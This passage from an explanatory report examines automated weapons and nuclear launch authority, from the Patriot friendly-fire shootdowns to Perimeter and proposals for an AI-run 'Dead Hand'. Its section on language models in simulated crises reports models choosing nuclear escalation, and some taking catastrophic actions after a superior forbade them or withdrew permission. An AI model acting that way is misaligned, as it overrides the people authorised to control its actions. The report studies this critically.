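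The table also shows that warning time depends partly on what other equipment a force has bought and kept working. A radar aircraft could, in principle, extend the warning from 86 seconds to 20 minutes, which is long enough to consult someone by telephone. But on the night the Gettysburg fired at the two jets, the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

Ballistic missiles climb above the horizon, so defenders on land can have more time. A course presentation published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven minutes for the longer-range Al Hussein. Within that time, the defenders had to detect the missile, predict where it would land and intercept it.

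The presentation also gives a reason to fire when in doubt. Failing to stop a missile could kill thousands, particularly if it carried chemical weapons, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake would kill fewer than ten. If we assume 1,000 deaths from a missile that isn't stopped and ten from a mistaken shot, and *p* is the chance that a track is a real missile, then firing leads to fewer expected deaths when 1,000*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds about 1%.

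This calculation explains why sensible people might choose automatic mode even though they know it makes mistakes. But it assumes that the interceptor works, that the missile would hit a crowded place, and that the only options are to fire or not to fire. Often a third option is to spend ten seconds checking whether a friendly aircraft is in the same airspace.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

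Patriot units' job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the units had no assigned role against aircraft. But they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March 2003 (Ding gives the date as 23 March), a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, which Ding quotes, found that the Patriot crew "had about one minute to decide whether to engage". US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed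 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Both inquiries describe the crew as deciding to fire. A stricter weapons control status would probably not have saved the Tornado, since even weapons hold allows self-defence. Once the computer had labelled the aircraft as a missile attacking the battery, the crew was permitted to fire and had a minute to question the label.

The British board also listed the battery's "autonomous operation" among the causes. The phrase seems to mean a battery working alone, without good links to headquarters, rather than a weapon firing by itself. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing on the incidents urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", and the briefing appears to have used the word in the same way. It separately recommended that crews operate Patriot manually rather than on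 automatic.

Two days after the Tornado's loss, by Ding's dates, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The battery had not launched anything, but the lock-on, a step towards firing, was enough to make the pilot fire a radar-seeking missile. It knocked out the battery but hurt nobody on the ground. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

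On 2 April a Patriot unit near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from bombing Baghdad and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile heading for the area the unit was defending.

The two shootdowns look rare or common depending on the comparison. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one for every 20,000. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 tracks in the whole campaign, and two of those were friendly aircraft. That is the 18% that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls unacceptable. (Ding's figure of 25% of 12 engagements includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.)

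The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley's 2007 study describes a culture among crews of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He also quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

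### The order to make the launchers ready

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units switched their launchers to standby but left the rest of the system on. Hawley explains that this let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

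CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy, gives a similar account. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate mode", and the system engaged the target a few seconds later. CNA is more critical of the operator, who had not examined the track before giving the order. A radar aircraft had already reported the F/A-18s as friendly, but Patriot had not connected that report with its own tracks.

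Central Command gave a different account in its official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The newspaper's report does not mention automatic mode or an order to make launchers ready. If the summary is literally correct, people deliberately ordered the shot.

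Hawley and CNA are probably right about what happened. Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, and CNA drew on its own study from 2005, so both had detailed evidence. Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had failed to terminate the engagement. That would be an odd charge against someone who had ordered the launch, but it makes sense if the missile left without his meaning it to. (Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.)

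The accounts may also differ less than they seem to. Hawley himself calls the order to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", and an official summarising the case could have described the order by its effect. Still, the account rests on two specialists rather than on a published official finding, and the Defense Science Board's public summary does not describe the order.

According to Central Command's summary, the operators grew more confident because a second battery reported the same missile. But Ding writes that Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, and Hawley attributes this false track to electromagnetic interference. The second report may therefore have come from the same fault, in which case it did not confirm that the missile existed. There was no missile, so the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18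 instead.

On Hawley's account, four conditions had to hold before Patriot would fire:

- The system was in automatic mode.
- It had classified a track as a ballistic missile that threatened the defended area.
- A launcher was ready.
- Nobody had halted the engagement.

All of these conditions except the launcher's readiness were already met when the tactical director gave his order, so the order supplied the only missing one, much as taking off a rifle's safety catch would if something were already pressing the trigger.

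Normally, a crew activates an automatic weapon before a target appears. CNA correctly treats the director's order as a decision to activate the weapon, but the order also triggered the launch because the supposed target was already present. When every other condition for firing already holds, changing a readiness state can be the launch decision, and the person who changes it may not realise that they have decided anything.

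The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, responded by requiring the batteries to get specific approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval could be given, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

A narrower fix would have been to return the units to semi-automatic mode before making the launchers ready, or to have the software require fresh approval for any track it had picked up while the launchers were on standby. The Department of Defense now requires controls that clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. A control labelled only "ready" does not meet that requirement if using it will launch a missile. Asking for confirmation would take a few seconds, which a Patriot crew can sometimes spare but a Phalanx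 crew usually cannot.

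## Authorising, standing down and automating nuclear launch

The Patriot officer near Karbala in 2003 launched a missile with an order he apparently meant only as preparation. Designers of nuclear forces try to prevent such accidents by dividing a launch among many people, so that no one can complete it alone. They also want missiles to leave within minutes of a president's order, and the American launch procedure is a compromise between the two aims.

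### From warning to launch

Planners prepare most nuclear strike options long before a crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how presidential guidance becomes a list of targets, how planners match weapons to those targets, and how lawyers review the result. The finished options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase nicknamed the football. In a crisis, the president would therefore mostly choose between sets of targets that others had already selected. Planners can put together a new option during the crisis, but only a small one if time is short.

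Suppose that another country launches ballistic missiles at the United States. In the published outline, the response goes roughly like this:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost immediately and pass the data to three command centres.
2. Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real. Officers hold an emergency conference and bring in more senior people until they reach the president.
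3. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars may pick up the missiles and confirm or contradict the satellites.
4. If the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, an officer at the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal "decision conference".
5. The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code from a card known as the biscuit.
6. The command centre turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the time of launch, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The centre could send it within a minute.
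7. Crews compare the codes with those on a sealed card from a safe. Crews of land-based missiles then enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time.

Land-based missiles could leave two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall either kind.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide whether to launch. The president could also wait and retaliate after the attack, since missiles on submarines at sea would probably survive it.

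Critics think the system pushes presidents to launch before an incoming attack lands. The land-based missiles sit in silos that an enemy can target, so the only way to save them is to launch them. Knight-Boyle quotes William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina making this argument. Defenders of the prompt-launch option reply that a president does not have to use it, and that advisers are unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack.

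A president could also order a strike when nobody has attacked, following much the same steps but without the deadline. Robert Kehler, a retired general, once ran Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking why the president was calling about nuclear weapons at all. Officers must refuse an illegal order but cannot veto a legal one. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead more often to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal.

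### Authority, authentication and ability

Only the president has the authority to order an American nuclear strike. Authentication proves that an order came from the president, and the crews have the ability to launch. People often confuse authority, authentication and ability when they talk about a president's "nuclear codes".

The codes on the biscuit, the card a US president carries, confirm the president's identity but do not launch weapons. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin. Losing the card deprived Reagan of his usual means of proving who he was, but it did not give his authority to anyone who found it.

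Crews have also been able to launch without authority. Until 1997, American submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside. The Pentagon ended this by fitting a coded control device.

Presidents have also sometimes delegated their authority. According to Knight-Boyle, from the 1960s until 1992 the head of North American air defence had advance permission to use low-yield nuclear weapons against an attack. The permission was severely restricted and applied only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. It resembled the permission a captain gives by switching a ship's gun to automatic mode, except that a person would still have decided whether to use the nuclear weapons.

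| | May order a launch | Can authenticate the order | Can make missiles leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| President with the card | Yes | Yes | Only through crews |
| President who has lost the card | Yes | Not in the usual way | Only through crews |
| Submarine crew before 1997, out of contact | No | No order to check | Yes |
| Missile crew today, before an order | No | No order to check | No, because it lacks the codes |
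| Missile crew today, after a genuine order | No, it carries out the order | Yes | Yes, if another crew also votes |

The last row reflects an unusual voting system. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, so one rogue crew cannot launch them. Even if all six officers in three crews refused, the other two crews could still launch, so at least four crews would have to withhold their votes to block it. If each vote needs both officers in a crew, four people could block the launch, one in each of four crews. Even then, an airborne command post can launch these missiles if the underground centres are out of action.

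### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Coded locks stop anyone holding a nuclear weapon from using it without permission from people elsewhere. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, describes the permissive action link, a device that blocks arming or launching until somebody enters the right code. Missile, submarine and bomber crews all depend on a code from outside, so a crew that wrongly believes the president has ordered a strike cannot carry one out.

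The two-person rule guards against the danger of a single insider. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two screened people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Two guards who did not understand a technician's work would not satisfy the rule.

Neither safeguard helps if the order is genuine but foolish. The president has the most power over a launch, yet needs nobody's agreement and is not subject to any two-person rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* draws a similar distinction between past reforms, which aimed to prevent unauthorised launches, and current proposals, which mostly aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

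The warhead has its own interlocks. Two switches, called stronglinks, keep electricity from the firing system until each receives a particular pattern of pulses. One pattern indicates human intent, and a human must enter it because the weapon must not store it. The other usually comes from sensors that detect the motion of a proper flight. Before these signals arrive, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any credible accident. A missile could therefore launch by mistake without its warhead producing a nuclear explosion.

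The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) updated the standards behind these safeguards, which officials said had not changed in substance since 1960. The standards now cover unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". The digital part will probably matter more as the armed forces replace old communications equipment, which was hard to hack mainly because it was not connected to the internet.

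### Alert levels and the 1991 stand-down

An alert level sets how quickly forces must be able to act. American forces use a scale called DEFCON, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way. Raising the alert level does not authorise a launch, but it can remove some of the steps needed before one, as changing the readiness state does for a rifle or a Patriot battery.

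Detargeting means removing real targets from a missile's computer. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, and in peacetime American land-based missiles are aimed at the open ocean. A crew gives them real targets by entering the number of a strike plan, which is already part of the launch procedure, so detargeting adds almost no delay. It could still save a city if a missile were launched by accident. Outsiders cannot verify detargeting because a missile looks the same whatever its target.

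De-alerting goes further by making a physical change that takes time to reverse. The clearest American example began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered all strategic bombers to stand down from alert. In the same address, archived by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he took land-based missiles due to be scrapped under the START arms-control treaty off alert. The orders covered 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991).

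Since 1957 a large share of the bombers had stood fuelled and armed, with crews living close by so that they could take off in minutes. On 28 September crews at all 11 bomber bases started their engines and taxied away from the alert area. The Oregon Daily Emerald's *Cold Warriors brace for new world reality* (1991) described airmen in Washington state who found their aircraft disarmed. Major Joe Nelson, who flew a refuelling tanker, had thought the news was a misprint.

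| Step towards launch | Before the stand-down | Afterwards | To reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons on the bomber | Loaded | Removed | Bring them from storage and load them |
| Crew | Beside the aircraft | Released from alert | Recall and brief them |
| Aircraft | In the alert area, fuelled | Moved away | Fuel and reposition it |
| President's authority | In force | Unchanged | Nothing to reverse |

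Loading the weapons is the slow part of returning a bomber force to alert. Analysts tend to estimate that the whole process takes a day or more, whereas a bomber already on alert needed only a few minutes to get moving. The order to reverse the stand-down could take seconds, but people would still have to carry it out.

The delay for a missile in a silo depends on what technicians have done to it. If they have locked a safety switch inside the silo, somebody has to go there and unlock it. Suppose 45 teams had to restore 450 missiles, and each visit took three hours including the drive. Each team would visit ten silos, so the first 45 missiles would be ready after three hours and the whole force after 30. In practice the Minuteman IIs never went back on alert, because the Air Force retired them.

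Bush asked for a Soviet response but did not make the stand-down conditional on one. Mikhail Gorbachev announced his own reductions days later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. The Soviets could verify part of the stand-down by using satellites to look for bombers in the alert areas. The continuous bomber alert has never resumed, according to the National Defense University's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. The newer land-based missiles and the submarines stayed on alert, so the president could still launch within minutes.

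A serious argument against deeper stand-downs is that, in a crisis, two rivals that had both removed their warheads might each hurry to put them back first, which could look like preparation for an attack. The danger is smaller if some weapons can survive an attack while off alert, because their owner has less reason to hurry.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they commissioned Perimeter, a system that went into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, including Valery Yarynich, an expert on nuclear command whose account is central to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

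Perimeter is normally dormant. In these accounts, it would pass the power to launch to a small duty crew in a deep bunker if three conditions held:

- The leadership or the General Staff had activated the system during a crisis.
- Sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure showed that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.
- The system had lost contact with the General Staff.

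The duty crew could then launch command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Those missiles could respond without further action by people at their silos, so the crew in the bunker would make the last human decision. Soviet engineers tested this part of the system in November 1984, when a command missile successfully ordered an intercontinental missile to launch.

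A fully automatic system would launch the command missiles once the three conditions were met. Hoffman writes that the Soviets considered and rejected such a system, but some former officials told American interviewers in the early 1990s of something closer to an automatic trigger. The account with a duty crew is supported by more detailed evidence and is probably right, but no outsider has inspected the system.

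It is unclear how much the crew would actually decide. The officers would be underground, cut off from their commanders and looking at signs that nuclear weapons had destroyed much of their country. If an earthquake, a severed cable and a sensor fault had produced those signs, the officers might have no independent way to find out. Their approval would be more than a formality only if they would sometimes wait or refuse, and nobody can tell from the design whether they would. They could at least do something the designers had not thought of, such as turning on an ordinary radio to hear whether Moscow was still broadcasting.

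Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Britain has a simpler way of dealing with the same problem. Each new prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister's decision may be years old by the time anyone opens the letter, but humans still make the decision and carry it out.

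Perimeter's present state is uncertain. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had even improved. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a public quarrel with Donald Trump. All three had a reason to make others believe in it, since a retaliation system deters only those who think it works. Their statements make it likely that something called Perimeter still operates, but we cannot tell from them which sensors it uses or whether the duty crew is still there.

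### The case for an American equivalent

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two nuclear deterrence specialists, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and other new Russian and Chinese systems were shortening the time between warning and impact. If that time became too short for people to detect an attack, reach the president and send an order, an enemy might think it could kill American leaders before they could respond.

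They considered relying more on retaliation after an attack, preparing to strike first when an attack seemed imminent, and moving American weapons closer to rivals so that those rivals faced the same pressure. They saw problems with each and instead suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces, using response decisions that people had made beforehand.

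Letting the president settle the response in advance is the most defensible part of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Presidents already choose from options that others prepared years earlier, and a president who decided during a calm week might choose better than one whom aides had woken eight minutes before impact. But somebody or something must still establish that the situation is the one the president had in mind, and Lowther and McGiffin would give that job to the machine.

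Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly supported military AI, except in nuclear command and control. Other critics pointed out that nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system on, and that an enemy could try to deceive it.

Submarines weaken the argument further. A shorter warning time is a grave problem for a country that must launch before an attack lands, whereas the United States can absorb an attack and still retaliate from the sea, provided that somebody with authority survives to give the order and can reach the submarines. It keeps airborne command posts for this purpose. Lowther and McGiffin are right that these arrangements could fail, but more aircraft, better radios and a clear line of succession would address that weakness without removing people from the decision.

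Their comparison with Perimeter also leaves out a difference. Perimeter reportedly waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. A system meant to respond within a shrinking warning time might have to act before any explosion, on a warning that could be false, as some past warnings have been.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Missile crews received a preliminary alert. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and judged the warning false within about six minutes.

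On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, but the number kept changing and the displays differed between command centres. A faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents was putting 2s in place of zeros in the messages. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which again showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

The Soviet alarm was harder to judge. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

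Petrov could not at first check the warning against radar, as the Americans had done, because Soviet radars could not yet have detected any missiles. Instead, he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the warning system, which the Soviets had rushed into service. He later said he had not been sure the alarm was false. His reasoning was sensible, but it would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike.

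None of these officers had the authority to launch, so it is too strong to say that any of them alone prevented a nuclear war. Petrov's report was one input to a chain of people who would still have had to decide. He kept a confident false warning from reaching them at a time of great tension.

A program that launched only if both satellites and radars detected an attack would have rejected both American alarms, perhaps faster than the officers did. It might also have rejected the Soviet alarm, once enough time had passed for the radars to detect any real missiles. People have the greatest advantage over software when the designers have not foreseen the fault, as with the training data in 1979, and somebody has to work out that what the screen shows does not make sense.

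Automatic retaliation is especially risky because real attacks are rare. Suppose that a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, that a convincing false alarm happens once a decade, and that the system never misses a real attack. In 1,000 years there would be, on average, one real alarm and 100 false ones, so a machine that retaliated against every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time. If a second, independent sensor wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 100, the machine would face one real and one false confirmed alarm, and would still be wrong half the time. The true numbers are unknown, but the second sensor would have to be extraordinarily reliable before anyone could accept the result.

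A machine that acts only after detecting nuclear explosions, as Perimeter is supposed to, would not have reacted to any of the three alarms. It is therefore safer than one that acts on a missile warning, but a terrorist bomb or a single accidental detonation could still trigger it if communications failed at the same time.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have recently tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the most detailed nuclear experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

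On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation also included accidents, in which the action carried out was more severe than the one the model had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets on or near a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks on an enemy's homeland were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing, although the models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is a reason for caution about letting a machine make decisions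 in the last minutes of a crisis.

A year earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. They put each model in charge of a high-stakes task that conflicted with avoiding a catastrophe, such as a nuclear strike. Some models took the catastrophic action without anyone urging them to, and some did so after a superior had forbidden it or withdrawn their permission to act alone. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous in this respect.

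These results do not show how likely a model would be to start a war. Payne's 21 games used only three models and his own scenarios, and a game about winning a nuclear crisis may invite nuclear use. Xu and colleagues designed their scenarios to encourage harmful actions. The models controlled no real forces and may have treated the exercise as fiction, and neither experiment tested human leaders in the same scenarios for comparison. Nobody has announced a plan to let such a model launch missiles.

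The experiments are better evidence against the assumption that a model trained to be helpful and harmless will share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. They also bear on a more likely use of models, advising the staff who advise a president. If a model's advice leaned towards escalation, a person could make every formal decision and still be misled about the options.

### What governments have promised

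The American, British and French governments have all promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. Britain's Ministry of Defence promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. A few months before the American review, in a joint paper for the 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments committed themselves to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use.

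China and Russia did not sign that paper. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese summary of the meeting included the point. This was the first such understanding between the two countries. It was narrower than the Western statements because it mentioned the decision but not the warnings and advice a leader would base it on.

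American law requires less than the official statements might suggest. The defence act for 2025 sets out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. The provision contains no explicit prohibition and no penalty.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stronger measure in its draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, from a separate bill, to ban AI in nuclear targeting, so software could still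 help choose targets.

The word "decision" could cause disputes. Lowther and McGiffin might say that their machine would only carry out a decision a president had already made, while a court or an inspector would probably look at what happened on the day and conclude that the machine had decided to launch. A clearer text would require a human act after the warning and before the launch.

The ban was not yet law at the end of November 2026. On 17 November, after the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) noted that Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November. Negotiators could keep, weaken or drop the ban.

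| Commitment | Covers warning and advice | Covers the decision | Covers carrying out the order | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Political promise |
| American defence act for 2025 | Only partly, through the checking of orders | Assumes that the president decides | Yes | Statement of policy in a statute |
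| Senate draft for 2027 | No | Yes | Only the decision to launch or detonate | None unless Congress passes it |

Outsiders can confirm that governments made these promises but can hardly tell whether they keep them. Compliance with American law is the easiest to check, since Congress can question officials in secret session, demand documents and withhold money. British and French legislators can also ask questions, but their governments need not reveal how the command systems work. In Lima, the United States and China gave each other no right of inspection.

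Bush's stand-down was far easier to verify than a requirement for human authorisation would be, because a bomber without a crew and weapons looks different from one that is ready to fly. A launch system that requires human authorisation looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a programmer could turn one into the other overnight. Inspectors might learn more by watching an exercise in which the duty crew deliberately does nothing, to see whether the launch order still goes through. But the exercise would show only how the system behaved that day, and no nuclear power has offered to let a rival watch one.

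## Whether a fully automated launch is technically possible

A launch is fully automated if, once somebody has activated the weapon, it fires when its sensors detect the right signal, without any further human action. People may still have designed the weapon, picked its targets years earlier and kept the power to stop it.

For more than a century, weapons have been able to attack without a person deciding to fire at that moment. A naval contact mine explodes when a ship's hull breaks one of the horns on its casing, and the crew that laid it may be hundreds of kilometres away by then. Newer weapons differ mainly in how far they can travel to find a target and how well they can tell objects apart before they fire.

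### What the weapon needs

An automated launch requires five things:

- A sensor, such as a radar, a microphone or a camera.
- Recognition, which means comparing what the sensor picks up with a target profile.
- A decision rule that turns a match into an action, for example "fire at the nearest match" or "wait until two sensors agree".
- A firing circuit that the weapon's own computer can operate.
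- No interlock (a switch, key or code) that needs a person after activation.

A weapon can sense a target, recognise it and apply a rule for firing without artificial intelligence. In a contact mine, a single horn performs all three functions. The Phalanx naval gun has performed them with a radar and a computer since about 1980.

Recognising the target is usually the hard part, particularly for a weapon that relies on a camera, but cheap computers have made image recognition far easier to fit into a small weapon. The Nvidia module in some Russian drones costs from $249, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Firing is easy by comparison, since a computer-controlled exploding drone only has to steer into its target and set off the warhead.

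In the narrowest sense, an automated launch is one in which a munition leaves its launcher without a human act. The evidence that this is possible comes from mines that release torpedoes and from air-defence batteries that fire in automatic mode. A drone that picks its own target is evidence of an automated attack, but usually not of an automated launch, because a person launches most drones and the automated act comes later, when the drone commits to its final dive.

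| Weapon | Who or what chose the target | Evidence of firing with no human act after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Captor mine | The mine | Strong for the design, but no known combat use |
| Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode | The system | Strong, and includes accidents |
| Harpy | The drone | Strong for the design, thin for combat |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Normally an operator | Conflicting |
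| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Weak |
| V2U | Reportedly the drone | Moderate |
| Drones with automatic terminal guidance | People, in standard use | None, since an operator designates the target |
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | The drones, on their maker's account | Weak |
| Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People chose the petrol station, and the drone was to choose the object | Fairly strong, but from one side of the war |

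### Mines, radar hunters and a sentry gun

Captor, an American mine, is the clearest case outside air defence. It selected a submarine, measured the range by sonar, and opened its capsule to release a torpedo when the submarine came close enough. The torpedo then ran its own search. The US Navy described the weapon openly and kept it in service for about two decades, so there is little reason to doubt that it could do this. How well it would have worked in war is less certain, because no Captor is publicly known to have attacked a submarine in wartime.

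The Harpy's manufacturer advertises it as a drone that finds and attacks radars without an operator, and several countries have bought it. There is little public evidence of the original Harpy destroying a particular radar in combat. Its Israeli successor, the Harop, adds a camera and a radio link so that an operator can pick the target and call off the attack.

South Korea's SGR-A1 is harder to classify because accounts of it conflict. Samsung Techwin built this fixed gun in the 2000s to monitor the border with North Korea. Its cameras detect people, and it can issue a spoken challenge requesting a password. Recognising a target is easier in a forbidden zone than in a street because the gun's owners may regard anyone who enters as an intruder. Press accounts in 2007 described an automatic mode in which the gun could fire without a human decision. In 2010 a company spokesman said the guns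 could automatically detect intruders but not automatically fire at them.

Both accounts could be true if the company never enabled the automatic mode in the guns it delivered. In normal use, the SGR-A1 finds possible targets and an operator chooses which to fire at. The gun has a sensor, recognition software and a motorised mount, and connecting these to the trigger would not be hard. Its design strongly suggests that its builders could have made an automatic gun, but it is little evidence that soldiers have ever used one on that border.

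### Libya and the V2U

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya listed it among "lethal autonomous weapons systems" that government forces had used against retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel wrote that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Newspapers around the world reported this as possibly the first time a drone had found and attacked people by itself.

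The panel's wording supports less than that. The panel described how people had programmed the drones but did not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target. A drone that keeps following a target picked by an operator can also finish its attack without a data link. But the panel added that the weapons could "fire, forget and find", and "find" suggests a search. STM, the manufacturer, has disputed the claim that the drone was fully autonomous. According to Just Security, STM says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes in full. STM has an interest in saying so, but it also knows the drone best. The public evidence does not settle whether a machine or a person chose the targets in Libya.

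The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is better documented. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, select and attack targets using its own camera and computer, and it has been in combat since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The recovered computer is better evidence than a brochure because it shows that the drone had the means to recognise objects, but it doesn't show that a given V2U used them to choose what it hit.

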